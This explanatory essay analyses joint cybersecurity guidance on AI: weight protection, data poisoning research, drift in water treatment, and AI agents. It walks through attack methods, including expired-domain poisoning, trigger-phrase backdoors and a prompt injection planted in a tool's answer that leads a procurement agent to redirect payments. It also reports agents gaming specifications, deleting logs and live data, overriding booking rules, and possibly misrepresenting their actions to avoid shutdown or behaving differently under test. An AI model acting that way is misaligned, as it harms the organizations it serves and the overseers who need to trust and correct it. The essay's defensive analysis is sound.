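Much of this advice is standard practice. The agencies marked many recommendations with codes from the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of precautions that CISA and NIST recommend to every organization, whether or not it uses AI. The advice on testing a model against adversaries, checking inputs for prompt injection and re-evaluating a model after an update has no code. Some ordinary security advice also lacks one, so the codes are only a rough guide to which advice is specific to AI.

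The agencies also recommend that whoever is responsible and accountable for an organization's cybersecurity have the same role in securing its AI. In a large company this would usually be the chief information security officer rather than the head of the data science team. This follows from treating AI as software, and it prevents two departments from each assuming that the other has secured the model.

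There is some evidence that this gap is real. The position paper *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of published work by "red teams", which simulate attacks to find weaknesses. None of the 69 papers on conventional red-teaming reported exploiting an AI component, and none of the 99 papers on AI red-teaming reported scanning a system or exploiting its conventional software. Published papers may not reflect everything red teams do, but a real attacker would look for the weakest point in either the AI or the conventional software.

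The agencies make the security chief responsible only for the cybersecurity of AI. Reading the rule more broadly would cause problems, because a security chief can tell whether a server is safe from intruders but has no special ability to judge whether the model running on it gives good answers. An organization still has to decide who is responsible for other aspects of the AI.

### Protecting the model weights

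The agencies consider the model weights the most valuable part of an AI system and call them "the essence of the AI system". The weights are the product of training, which for an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power, a large collection of data and many technical refinements. They are also easy to carry, since a model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes and would fit on a cheap memory stick.

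NSA and its co-authors therefore want organizations to "aggressively isolate" the weights, for example in a separate, highly restricted part of the network. They recommend limiting access to a few privileged users and requiring two people to act together, so that one dishonest or careless employee cannot copy the weights. Organizations should encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a device built to protect them. They should also switch off communication hardware they don't need and guard against side channels, which are signals, such as a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions, that can leak information.

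Encrypting stored weights protects them only partly, because a computer ordinarily has to decrypt them to run the model. An intruder who controls the server may be able to copy them at that point, so limits on access matter as much as encryption.

Locking up the weights also does not prevent the theft in the insurance example, in which a competitor copies the model's behavior by asking it questions. An organization can make this harder by watching for large numbers of repetitive queries. The agencies also advise returning no more data than the task requires, to hinder attackers who try to work backward from a model's answers to the data behind it. For example, a diagnostic model might report "possible tumor" without an exact probability. This gives an attacker less information, but a doctor may have good reason to want the probability.

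Hiding a copy of a model achieves little if anyone can download the weights from the internet, although the organization still needs to make sure that nobody has altered its copy. Secrecy becomes important if the organization has trained the model further on its own confidential data. CISA officials Lai and Spring pointed out in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model. They wrote that a risk-neutral policy would restrict access to the model as tightly as access to the data.

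### "AI systems are software systems"

This sentence comes from the conclusion of *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. The agencies concluded from it that organizations should prefer AI systems that are secure by design. Lai and Spring made the same claim more forcefully, to correct the "mysticism" they saw in discussions of AI. CISA lists their post with the three joint documents among its AI publications.

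If AI is software, its developers should give known flaws standard identification numbers, so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning is about. They should publish a "software bill of materials", a list of components that lets customers check whether they are using a faulty one. They should also stop model files from running hidden code. Lai and Spring complained that AI engineers had often skipped this kind of routine work.

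Lai and Spring's best argument is that attackers want a result and may not need to attack the model to get it. For example, a burglar trying to get past a security camera that uses AI to recognize people could design a jacket with a pattern that confuses the model, but it may be much easier to log in to the camera's server with a stolen password and change the results. They concluded that attacks specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. That seems right for most organizations, and it justifies the documents' emphasis on patching, access control and suppliers.

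The claim is weaker when the flaw is in the model itself. Imagine a pharmacy program that gives children ten times the correct dose because a programmer misplaced a decimal point. Another programmer can find and correct that line without changing the rest of the program. If a diagnostic model misses tumors near the collarbone, the cause lies somewhere in millions of learned numbers rather than in a line of code. The developer can retrain the model on more pictures of such tumors, but this changes numbers that the model also uses to find other tumors, so it may get worse at those.

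The agencies seem to have recognized this, since their only advice under the heading "Update and patch regularly" is to run a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security whenever the organization installs a different version of the model.

Prompt injection shows the difference more clearly. It resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a box on a web page, such as one meant for a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with "parameterized queries", which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

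In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, argued that no equivalent fix may ever exist for language models. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next. If a job applicant hides the words "approve this candidate" in a résumé, the model has no built-in way to distinguish them from the recruiter's instructions. Developers can train it to resist such text, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. David C recommended limiting what the system can do when an attack succeeds, and suggested that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is intolerable.

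NCSC co-wrote the April 2024 document, in which the agencies recommended checking and cleaning inputs to "reduce the risk" of such attacks. David C's post is consistent with that advice but gives a much clearer warning that the risk will remain.

Later research suggests that the problem extends well beyond prompt injection. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky et al., 2026), a RAND report, identified 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI. Most differed fundamentally from traditional software flaws, and many could be only partly patched. The researchers advised treating some of them as structural risks, to be limited through system design and monitoring.

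Defenders of the software view can fairly reply that ordinary computing has unpatchable flaws too. Sinha and colleagues cited Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure set of rules for directing internet traffic that is too entrenched to replace. Engineers manage both by blocking the specific attacks they can and adding layers of protection against the rest. An organization can likewise build a reasonably secure system around an insecure model.

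Spring and Bawa gave the other reply in *AI Red Teaming*, also written for CISA. They argued that the features people consider special to AI are old problems in software testing. Software was already endangering lives in the 1980s, when flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. One cause was a race condition, an error in which operations happen in the wrong order, often unpredictably. Tiny changes in input can also drastically change how software behaves. A few altered bytes once let attackers take complete control of machines running NGINX, a popular web server.

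Spring and Bawa also cited Rice's theorem, which states roughly that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given nontrivial property. They inferred that ordinary software is unpredictable as well. But engineers can still prove that a particular program behaves correctly, and they sometimes do. Proving that a model recognizes tumors is much harder, because nobody can write down exactly what counts as a picture of a tumor.

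These replies show that testers can apply software testing methods to AI, but not that developers can repair AI as they repair other software. The fault in the Therac-25 was hard to find, but it lay in code that developers could correct. Sinha and colleagues themselves noted that more than a decade of research on adversarial examples in image recognition had made little progress.

A flaw's effect arguably matters more than its cause. If a command makes a system leak patients' records, that is a security flaw whether the command exploited a database or a language model. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies' policies on reports of security flaws and found that AI companies already tend to classify flaws this way. Among the 48 companies whose policies mentioned AI flaws, copying a model by querying it was in scope for 90%, prompt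 injection for 71%, and hallucination for only 17%. So a company may accept that its model is software and still not count a false answer as a security flaw.

### A hospital installs a diagnostic model

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* was written for organizations that run AI models built by others on their own servers. For example, a hospital might run an outside company's model that flags possible tumors on chest X-rays.

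Radiology would first go to the hospital's IT department, which would check that the planned server met its usual standards. The company would have to provide a threat model. The hospital's security chief would be accountable for the new system's security, and the hospital would record the risks it was prepared to accept. Technicians would encrypt the weights and set the firewall so that the server could exchange data only with the X-ray archive and the doctors' workstations.

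The hospital should write its security requirements into the contract, including how to report a flaw. The company may not already have a procedure, since Piao and colleagues found that 36% of AI vendors had no public channel for such reports.

When the model arrived, technicians would load it on an isolated machine and scan it for malicious code. They would also compute its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the one the company supplied. A match would show that the hospital had received the file the company meant to send, but not whether the company had trained the model well or whether someone had poisoned the training data.

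If the hospital then adjusted the model to suit its own scanners, it would have to retest the model's accuracy and resistance to attack. It would keep the earlier version in case the new one failed. It would also log the X-rays that went in and the results that came out. The logs would help in investigating an attack but would create another store of patients' records, so the 2023 guidelines advise treating logs as sensitive data.

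Once the model was in use, radiologists could submit X-rays and read the results, but only a few administrators could change anything. Staff would learn to recognize suspicious emails. They would also watch for data drift, which might occur if the hospital bought a scanner that produced sharper images than those the model was trained on. If the company sent a new version, the hospital would evaluate it fully before switching to it.

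A hospital that did all this would be much harder to rob or sabotage. The work would also be expensive, and a small hospital might struggle to find the specialists to do it. The agencies allow for this by telling readers to adapt the practices to their circumstances, but they don't say which ones a hospital with little money should do first.

### What the hospital would still have to ask

The hospital could follow every step and still not know whether the model worked equally well for all its patients. The agencies call for accuracy tests, but not for separate results for different groups. Suppose 1,000 patients have tumors, and the model finds 855 of the 900 tumors in white patients and 70 of the 100 in Black patients. Overall, it finds 92.5% of the tumors, which might be within the hospital's "acceptable limits", but it misses 5% of the tumors in white patients and 30% of those in Black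 patients.

The document also doesn't address whether patients have agreed to let a model examine their X-rays, or to let the company use them to improve its product. It covers keeping unauthorized people away from the data, whereas consent concerns what authorized people may do with it. *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* comes closer by advising organizations to consider their privacy obligations and find out whether a supplier will train on their data. A hospital that followed this advice might learn that the law required consent, but even a legal use of the X-rays could surprise patients.

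The hospital also has to decide whether to use the model at all. The model might find more tumors but also raise so many false alarms that healthy patients undergo needless biopsies, or the hospital might do more good by hiring another radiologist. The 2023 guidelines tell providers to be confident that AI is the most appropriate way to do the job. The 2024 deployment guidance has no equivalent for the hospital. It calls for checking whether the system and its use fall within the hospital's risk tolerance, which is a narrower test because a useless model could still be low-risk.

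The agencies would probably reply that they did not set out to answer these questions. The 2023 guidelines described tests of safety and fairness as "out of scope", but still told developers to carry them out before release. The deployment guidance is titled as advice on security, and NSA presented it as the start of a series whose planned topics included data security, identity management, testing and incident response, but not fairness or consent. Few people would want an intelligence agency to decide how hospitals obtain consent from patients, and other institutions are better qualified to deal with such matters. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration approves medical devices.

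This is a good reply on consent and on accuracy across groups. A document covering everything would be longer and probably worse, and the agencies have no particular expertise in medicine. Whether a narrow scope has political effects is a separate question.

The reply is less convincing on whether to use the model at all, because that is partly a security question. If nobody can patch a weakness in the hospital's model, the hospital has to decide whether it can accept the remaining risk, and sometimes the most secure choice is not to install the model. David C made this point about language models in 2025, and the agencies could have made it in 2024 without going beyond their scope.

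## AI as a data supply chain and as part of industrial plant

The hospital's hash check could not detect poisoned training data, a problem the Center and five other agencies addressed in May 2025. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) reasons that a machine-learning model gets its decision rules from data, so anyone who can change the data can change the rules. That December, CISA and its partners addressed the use of such models to help run power stations and waterworks, where a wrong answer can injure people. Both times, the agencies also covered failures that can happen without an attacker.

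### Three risks to AI data

The agencies call the first risk the data supply chain. Few organizations collect all of their own data. An insurer might buy a claims model from a small company that adapted a larger company's model, which was trained on text from millions of websites. Bad data at the start of that chain can affect every later model, and the insurer has no direct way to inspect that data.

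NSA and its co-authors recommend recording where data came from and who has changed it. Whoever revises a dataset should add a digital signature, a code that proves who approved that version and reveals any later alteration. Suppliers should certify that their data and models are free from "known compromised data". A supplier can honestly certify this and still pass on poisoned data that nobody has noticed, because the certificate covers only known problems.

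The agencies describe filtering bad data out of web-scale collections as a "best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods. They advise organizations that cannot check data gathered from the web not to use it for now. But a small company can follow that advice and still buy a language model trained on much the same websites. For such purchases, the agencies recommend choosing a reliable supplier and reviewing its security claims.

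The second risk is "maliciously modified data", which includes poisoning, though several problems under this heading involve no malice. A dataset may contain accidental duplicates, lack notes on its origins, or represent some cases badly. To address poor representation, the agencies recommend representative training data and regular audits for systematic errors. These steps might have helped the hospital whose model missed far more tumors in Black patients than in white ones. But the agencies justify them by accuracy, not fairness to patients, and cite an executive order against "ideological bias" in government AI.

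The third risk is data drift, which can have ordinary causes. For example, a merger may change which employees open which files, causing a model trained to detect break-ins to flag normal work as an attack.

### Poisoning through expired web domains

The agencies' best-documented example of poisoning comes from Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many image collections are too large, or raise too many copyright and privacy problems, for their makers to hand out the pictures themselves. The makers publish a list of web addresses and captions instead, and anyone who wants to train a model downloads the pictures. An attacker can exploit the delay:

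1. A dataset maker lists the address of a photograph on a garden center's website, with the caption "apple tree in blossom".
2. The garden center closes and stops paying for its domain name, but the address stays on the list.
3. An attacker buys the domain and puts a different picture at the old address. The attacker cannot change the caption, but can look for domains whose captions suit the purpose.
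4. A company later downloads the collection, receives the new picture with the old caption, and trains a model on both.

In "split-view poisoning", a dataset's maker and its later users see different things at the same web address. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

An attacker might need far fewer images. In a private test, the researchers replaced 1,000 of the images, or 0.00025%, and trained a model on the result. Their attempts to make it misclassify a chosen picture succeeded 60% of the time. In a second test, they got an image filter to flag a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

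They also bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the visitors, without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then searched two of the datasets for signs of such an attack and found none.

These figures describe the datasets and domain prices of the time. The researchers warned the datasets' maintainers, and six of the ten adopted integrity checks, in which the maintainer publishes a hash of each picture and the downloader rejects any picture that doesn't match. NSA recommended the same defense in 2025 but repeated the $60 figure in the present tense. Hashes work well against this attack if people check them, but the check also rejects pictures that a website's owner has innocently resized.

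Hashes cannot protect data that a company collects fresh from the web, because there is no trusted earlier version to compare it with. For such data, the agencies suggest accepting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the company would also reject a lot of genuine but rare material.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on snapshots that it makes on a published schedule. Someone can add false text to an article just before it is copied. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but their corrections to the live page don't remove the false text from the snapshot. The agencies recommend copying articles in random order, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them.

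### How few documents are enough

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This was reassuring because it implied that an attacker would need more poison as datasets grew. A team from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The largest learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the smallest ordinarily learned from about a twentieth as many.

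The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They aimed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. Here, the model would produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers also trained versions of the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of clean data. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

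The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

This casts doubt on the agencies' advice, five months earlier, to add enough good data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. The 13-billion-weight models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest and were just as vulnerable. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues further trained an existing model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In another test, training on clean data after the poisoning slowly weakened the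 backdoor, so good data may help more when developers add it afterward than when they mix it with the poisoned examples.

Anthropic said the study's team chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure, and that harmful behavior such as writing insecure code may be harder to plant. The team did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and its models were much smaller than today's leading ones. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, a paper from September 2026, found in experiments that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed.

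An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, which is harder than writing them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds of this for comments posted on public web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. About 72% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters developers use to remove junk. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Nobody could do that by hand, but it is feasible with automated commenting.

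Graf and colleagues simulated a common way of cleaning poisoned training data, in which an AI system rewrites the text. The rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. They also trained models on comments that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After ordinary chatbot training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and the larger ones kept less than 15%.

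So 250 is not a general threshold for poisoning a model. But developers can no longer assume that a dataset is safe because it is large, which supports the agencies' emphasis on checking where data come from.

### Drift and the missing attacker

Poisoning is clearly a security problem because someone has tampered with the data. Drift, which NSA calls "a natural and expected occurrence", is a maintenance problem that a company would have even without attackers. The remedies for drift are to monitor a model's inputs and outputs, correct errors in the data and retrain the model regularly.

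In practice, it is hard to tell drift from an attack. The agencies' rule of thumb is that a slow change in a model's performance is more likely to come from drift, and an abrupt one from an attacker. One of their own examples of drift doesn't fit this rule. If a data supplier switches from miles to kilometers, every distance jumps by about 60% overnight without an attack.

Other studies report similar cases. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* found that the COVID pandemic suddenly degraded models that predict patients' deaths. Giving more weight to recent data, or training only on the last six months before the change, did not prevent this. *An online intelligent detection method for slurry density* found both sudden and gradual drift in measurements from a working mineral-processing plant. An attacker could also alter data gradually to avoid notice.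 The agencies' rule may be useful for deciding what to check first, but it cannot show whether there was an attack.

### AI in operational technology

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the controllers that open valves in a chemical plant. In the December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners set out four principles for adding AI to it:

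- Understand AI. Staff should learn how it can fail, and keep the skills to run the plant without it.
- Consider AI use in the OT domain. Operators should ask whether AI is better than an established technology, and find out what their suppliers' AI features do and where the plant's data go.
- Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks. Operators should decide who is responsible for what, and test the AI on separate equipment before connecting it to the live plant.
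- Embed oversight and failsafe practices. People should take part in critical decisions, and the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

The second principle includes the question that the 2024 guidance never put to the hospital, whether to use AI at all.

The two signatories from outside the Five Eyes were Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. BP and several security companies contributed to the text, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, which sell the kind of monitoring the agencies recommend. Their commercial interest is a reason to examine that advice carefully, though plant operators do need some way to detect faults.

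The agencies expect simpler predictive models to run close to the machinery and language models to be used mostly in the business offices. In an unusually firm warning, they write that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI can be unreliable and make things up. The warning appears in a table of risks, not among the principles.

The advice is sound, but it doesn't address how a model can indirectly affect safety decisions made by people. For example, an engineer might ask a language model to summarize a year of maintenance reports, then use the summary to decide which repairs can wait. If the summary omits a sticking pressure valve and the engineer leaves it unrepaired, the model has caused the mistake even though the engineer made the decision.

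"Safety" here means functional safety, or protection from physical harm. A pressure valve, for example, has to open before a boiler bursts. The agencies cite IEC 61508, an international standard on the subject, and insist that "humans are responsible for functional safety". They expressly exclude fairness, bias, ethics and the misuse of AI, and refer readers to NIST for those topics. The guidance doesn't cover a water company's AI that keeps sending repair crews to rich neighborhoods first, even if poorer customers spend weeks with leaking pipes.

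This meaning is narrow, but it makes physical harm a central concern of a security document. The agencies list drift among the risks and warn that it can reduce safety and availability. They want operators to set safe limits and switch to a non-AI system if the model's results cross them. They want response plans to cover AI failures as well as attacks.

### A water plant with no intruder

Waterworks add a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump and sink. Too little leaves the water cloudy and makes disinfection less effective. Operators traditionally find the right dose with a jar test, in which they try several doses on samples of the incoming water. The test is slow, so engineers have begun to use AI. *Innovative approaches to greywater micropollutant removal* describes a model that predicts the dose from eight measurements, including the water's flow, temperature, acidity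 and turbidity (cloudiness).

Some cities already rely on AI to dose chemicals in water treatment. Daejeon, South Korea, planned to have a system in full operation from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. K-water (2025), the country's state water company, describes models that are built on one to three years of data, update their predictions every one to five minutes, and control the dosing. People have little involvement in setting chemical doses at its Hwaseong plant, according to a summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government.

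Suppose a town's water plant trains a dosing model on data from two years of mild weather. In the third year, a wildfire burns the hills upstream, and the autumn rain washes fine ash into the river. The training data included no water like this, and the model keeps setting doses that used to work. The water leaving the plant gets cloudier and some people may fall ill, even though nobody has entered the network or altered the model or its data.

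The fire is hypothetical, but research on water treatment describes the same kind of problem. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), which applied machine learning at a working drinking-water plant, warns that bad weather can lead such a system to choose the wrong dose. A review of AI in water filtration, *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems*, adds that models can deteriorate when the seasons change or when someone replaces a sensor.

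The town has had a safety failure in the ordinary engineering sense, but not a cybersecurity incident under the American legal definition. Nobody acted without authority or broke a security policy, the data are still secret and unaltered, and the system is running.

Now suppose the river carries only ordinary mud, but an intruder has adjusted the turbidity sensor to read too low. The model again chooses too small a dose. In both cases, the first sign of trouble in the control room may be a second instrument showing cloudy water leaving the plant. Either way, the operators should first run a jar test, set the dose by hand and, if necessary, stop supplying the water. The best argument for covering drift and attacks in one plan is that operators can take all these steps before they know the cause.

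After that, the two cases need different treatment. For the ash, the operators need a water chemist and a model retrained on the new conditions. For the intruder, they need investigators to disconnect the affected equipment, preserve the logs and look for other tampering. Retraining the model in that case would be a mistake, because it would learn from the false readings. *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems* warns that continual retraining can pass on sensor errors even when nobody has interfered, so the operators should check the sensor first in either case.

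NSA's rule of thumb could mislead operators. Heavy rain can turn a river brown within hours, while a saboteur could adjust the sensor slightly each week. Operators who relied on the rule would mistake the sudden change for an attack, and the gradual one for natural drift that calls for retraining the model. CISA and its partners advise comparing the AI's results with other sensors and logging its decisions under a separate identity, which would help operators more.

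A case that did not involve AI shows how easily people assume there was an attacker. In February 2021, someone at the waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, raised the setting for lye, which controls acidity, from 100 parts per million to 11,000. An employee noticed and changed it back. The local sheriff blamed a "bad actor", and the story made news worldwide. About two years later, the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion, according to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* The former city manager said the employee who reported the change had probably made it by accident.

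By then, officials had cited Oldsmar in support of a $1 billion grant program and new cybersecurity rules for waterworks. Those may have been good policies anyway, since investigators found weaknesses at the plant, including an operating system that Microsoft no longer supported. But better network security does not stop an authorized employee from typing the wrong number, or a model from misjudging ash. Limiting how far a person or model can change the dose at once would help with typing errors and many attacks. It would not help when a model misjudges ash and changes the dose too little, so the plant would still need someone to test the water.

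## AI agents as users with privileges

The Australian-led *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, published on May 1, 2026, was the first joint guidance from the Five Eyes agencies devoted to AI agents. The agencies treat an agent as a user of the network, with an identity, permissions and tasks. The dosing model at the water plant can get one number wrong, but an agent in the same control room could also email the chemical supplier, order more coagulant and pay the bill.

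The guidance that NCSC-NZ co-wrote concentrates on agents that run on a large language model. Other software connects the model to tools, outside data and a memory. A person sets a goal, such as "minimise downtime for this server", and the model works out the steps and takes them. A chatbot can draft a complaint to a supplier, but an agent can also send it, read the reply and cancel the order. Some agents also start "sub-agents" to handle parts of a task.

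The agencies treat AI systems as software, as they did in 2024. They call them "fundamentally IT systems" and want organizations to manage agents under their existing cybersecurity rules. But many of the recommendations now concern what the AI system might do to everything around it.

### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task requires. For example, a calendar bot might be able to see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person using it.
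- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices during setup. In one scenario, a customer-support agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at startup. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can use those stale permissions, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
- Behavior risks arise when an agent acts in ways its developers did not expect, or when an attacker manipulates it. An agent with the goal of keeping a system running might switch off security updates, because installing them requires a restart. This is "specification gaming", which means achieving a goal as worded while defeating its purpose.
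- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and the outside world. One agent may invent a fact, and other agents may then accept it as true and act on it.
- Accountability risks come from the difficulty of finding out why something happened and who is responsible. If several agents each handle part of a payment and it goes wrong, their separate logs may not show which of them caused the error.

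The categories overlap. Under behavior, the agencies describe an employee who asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which could have been evidence of wrongdoing. It does exactly what the employee asked, and it can because the organization lets it change files almost anywhere and take orders from people outside the IT team. The simplest remedy is to reduce its access, which an administrator can control much more precisely than its behavior.

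The agencies also warn that agents may act differently during tests, misrepresent what they have done to avoid being shut down, or conceal vulnerabilities they find. The guide cites no particular experiments, so readers cannot tell from it how common such behavior is.

### The procurement agent

In the agencies' fullest example, an organization uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's decisions. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, which lets the attacker change contracts and approve payments.

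The agencies leave the details open, but the attack might work like this:

1. The agent uses an outside tool to look up delivery dates. Nobody has examined the tool closely, because delivery dates are not secret.
2. The attacker breaks into the tool and adds a sentence to its next answer, saying that a supplier has a new bank account and the contract needs updating.
3. The model treats the sentence as an instruction. The agent has permission to edit contracts, so it changes the account number.
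4. The supplier sends a genuine invoice for $40,000, and the agent approves it.
5. A payment agent, which trusts the procurement agent, sends the money to the attacker.

The logs record an authorized agent approving an invoice, which is its normal work, so nothing triggers an alert. The attacker, who could not have edited the contract directly, has used what the agencies call a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its power.

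To prevent this, the agencies recommend in their guide that an agent have only the access its task requires and that its credentials expire when the job is done. They also recommend that the system check permissions at every request, that agents use only approved tools, and that separate agents read information and act on it. Under the guide, a person should approve actions with serious consequences, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions those are. Agents should also not be able to alter the logs.

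Some of these measures would help much more than others. If the agent could read contracts but not edit them, the attack would fail at the third step. Human approval would stop it at the fourth if the approver checked the account number with the supplier, but not if the approver looked only at the amount.

The agencies also recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and making it prove that it is running unmodified code. These measures protect against impostors, but here the real agent made the mistake while using its own keys and running unmodified code.

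Human approval is also hard to scale. A manager who spends ten seconds on each of 300 purchases a day needs 50 minutes and will probably notice very little. The agencies recognize that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and they want approval for actions where mistakes would do serious harm. But if the company requires approval only above $5,000, an attacker can steal $4,900 at a time without needing approval.

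### From property to personnel

In 2024 the agencies mostly wanted to prevent unauthorized access to the AI system, especially its weights. An agent still needs that protection, but it also has its own credentials, and the organization has to decide what they allow it to access.

Much of the agencies' advice on AI agents resembles how organizations manage employees, although the agencies never call an agent an employee. They want each agent to be a "distinct principal" with its own identity, and they want a registry of agents and their roles. A new agent should start with little autonomy and get more as its operators come to understand it, like an employee on probation. The agencies also warn that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an "insider threat", a term that usually refers to disloyal or careless staff.

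Australia's separate guidance for government agencies also calls for the secure decommissioning of agents along with their data, memory and tools, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*. An employer similarly collects a departing worker's laptop and keys. In some ways a contractor is a closer comparison, since a contractor may come in for one job with a pass that expires that evening.

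Ordinary programs have long had accounts and permissions. A nightly backup program may be able to read every file in a company, but an administrator can work out in advance what it will do with them. An agent chooses its own steps, so the administrator has to consider what it might do with its access, as a manager would with an employee.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) reported that organizations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what authority it should have. An IT department cannot set those limits alone. For example, the purchasing department has to decide how much a procurement agent may spend, as it would for a new buyer.

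### Where the comparison fails

The risk of dismissal and prison keeps some purchasing clerks from taking bribes, but an AI agent has no salary or liberty to lose. The agencies suggest giving agents trust scores and lowering them after unusual behavior, although a lower score only restricts what an agent can do next. Responsibility has to rest with people, so the agencies tell organizations to define legal accountability and ownership of risks in their policies.

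In other ways an agent is easier to manage than a clerk. A company can test it on thousands of simulated purchases, record everything it does, cut off its access in seconds and restore an earlier version. But the agencies warn that agents may behave differently during tests, which makes good test results less reassuring.

A company can also copy an agent, which weakens the old fraud safeguard of requiring two people to approve a payment. Suppose each of two clerks misses one fraudulent invoice in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. Two copies of the same model may miss the same invoices, in which case the second check adds almost nothing. The agencies recommend having agents check each other's work and requiring several agents to approve decisions with moderate stakes. They don't advise using different models, though that would make the checks more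 independent.

The most serious difference is that the text an agent reads can redirect it. If an invoice includes the words "approve immediately and skip the usual checks", a clerk knows that the supplier wrote them and may become suspicious. An agent may obey them, just as a model may obey a line hidden in a résumé. People fall for fraudulent emails too, but a fraudster usually has to impersonate the boss to give a clerk orders, which may not be necessary with an agent.

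The agencies say input controls can "partially mitigate" many such risks. Some companies have admitted that prompt injection may never be solved, according to CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*. Prompt injection also limits the comparison with insider threats, because an employer can look for debts or grudges among its staff, but an agent can do harm without any motive.

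Agents can also miss rules that most human assistants would know without being told. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) connected the case to the guide's warning about specification gaming.

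The agencies recommend giving agents explicit "do-not-do" rules, but nobody can think of every rule in advance, and agents do not always follow the rules they have. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) described an agent that deleted a technology company's live data while trying to fix a problem, even though its instructions prohibited guessing and running destructive commands.

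Comparing agents to employees is therefore more useful for deciding what they can access than for predicting how they will behave. A company can apply its existing rules on who can access which systems and who approves large payments, but it should not assume that an agent will use its access sensibly. The agencies concede that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, without explaining which parts fail.

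### Whether to use an agent, and how soon

The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping it. For instance, a company that wants an agent to write a weekly report might find that nobody reads the report and stop producing it. Until security practices, tests and standards mature, the agencies recommend putting resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

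The agencies' May 2026 advice goes further than the earlier documents by specifying what kind of work agents should do and which goals should come before saving money. The 2024 deployment guidance assumed that the organization had already chosen a system, and the December 2025 guidance told plant operators to ask whether AI was better than established technology.

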